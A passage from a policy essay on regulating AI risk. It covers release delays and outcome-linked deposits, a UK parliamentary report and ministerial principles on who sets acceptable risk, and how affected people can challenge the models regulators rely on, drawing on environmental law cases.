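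For expensive measures like that delay, it makes sense to ask whether the decision is reversible and whether waiting would bring useful evidence. A developer can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers but not one that people have downloaded, so the case for waiting is much stronger before a downloadable release, especially if a test due in three months could change someone's mind. But a rule that always follows the highest estimate would let anyone block a release by giving a high enough number. A regulator could require independent support for the estimate and make the delay lapse unless new evidence justifies extending it.

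The seabed negotiations suggest another option: making the terms depend on who turns out to be right. Suppose a developer is confident that few attackers will get past its safeguards and the regulator isn't. The developer could deposit $50 million, which it would lose if more than 8% got past in the first six months. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance of that, the expected cost is $2.5 million, probably far less than the cost of a delay. If the developer refuses, the regulator has some reason to doubt its estimate, although the developer might just be averse to risk. This works only if someone can measure the outcome after release and the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

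### Who defines acceptable risk

None of these rules can set the limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18, concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers should inform those decisions. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

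Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators the most legitimate bodies to set thresholds, and Touzet and colleagues leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers. This position is sound because a developer that chose its own limit would be deciding how much danger other people should face for its benefit, and technical experts have no special authority to make that decision for them. A government isn't neutral either, particularly one that hopes AI will make the economy grow, so it matters that Parliament can question its choice.

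The committee also pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee any action when its safety assessment differs from a company's. A shared model would make that difference easier to understand, but the company could still deploy its system. The committee therefore lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as another gap.

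On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI for good (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). None of the four states how much risk is acceptable. Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it but remains "highly uncertain" about this. If ministers wait for experts to agree before setting a limit, the decision could be delayed for a long time.

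### Who can afford to object

Once a limit has legal force, the people it affects will want to challenge the model behind it, and some can afford to do so much more easily than others. At SaferAI's estimated cost per scenario, a set of nine would cost about $90,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer but a great deal for a small charity. Time can be an even bigger obstacle. One scenario takes eight weeks, so an objector with 42 days to comment, as in the Aricept case, couldn't finish one.

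Complexity can also protect the officials who use a model. *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual, 2010) argues that American policymakers too often treat models as "answer machines". Officials who think they are merely receiving a result feel no duty to acknowledge the value judgements that went into it, such as whose health to count. They can then present a political choice as a scientific finding.

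American courts have often let agencies' models stand. McGarity and Wagner (2003) observed in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* that judges generally defer to the Environmental Protection Agency's models despite extensive nitpicking by affected parties. The legal scholar Robert Glicksman found only one reported case in which a court struck down a Forest Service model, although several other challenges looked credible. Wagner and colleagues add that an outdated model behind a final rule is generally safe from challenge, while revising it brings new rounds of oversight. Agencies therefore have a reason to leave old models alone, as OFHEO did.

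Other courts have made the opposite mistake and rejected a model because it was uncertain. American regulators banned a type of formaldehyde insulation from homes and schools after a model predicted a higher risk of cancer. A court overturned the ban, largely because the model extrapolated from one large study of rats. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," it wrote. Another court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on an air pollution model that the agency hadn't checked against local measurements, even though others had validated it elsewhere. A model of catastrophic AI risk would fail both standards. If lawmakers want a regulator to act on such estimates before anyone can validate them, they should say so in the statute.

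A British dispute over crop spraying suggests that independent expert criticism helps a challenger with few resources. The government's model of the risk to bystanders left out exposure that builds up over years and people who are especially vulnerable, such as children. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent public body, had criticised the model, so the campaigner who took the government to court had expert objections to draw on. The High Court ruled against the government, but the Court of Appeal examined the same assumptions and reversed the decision.

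An AI regulator could charge developers a fee and use it to pay for independent reviews on behalf of the people their systems could harm. It could also accept objections in plain words and have its own staff enter them in the model. For example, a hospital manager might know that every hospital in the region depends on the same software supplier but not know how to add that to the model. The regulator's staff could add the shared supplier, rerun the model and publish the manager's objection along with the change in the estimate.
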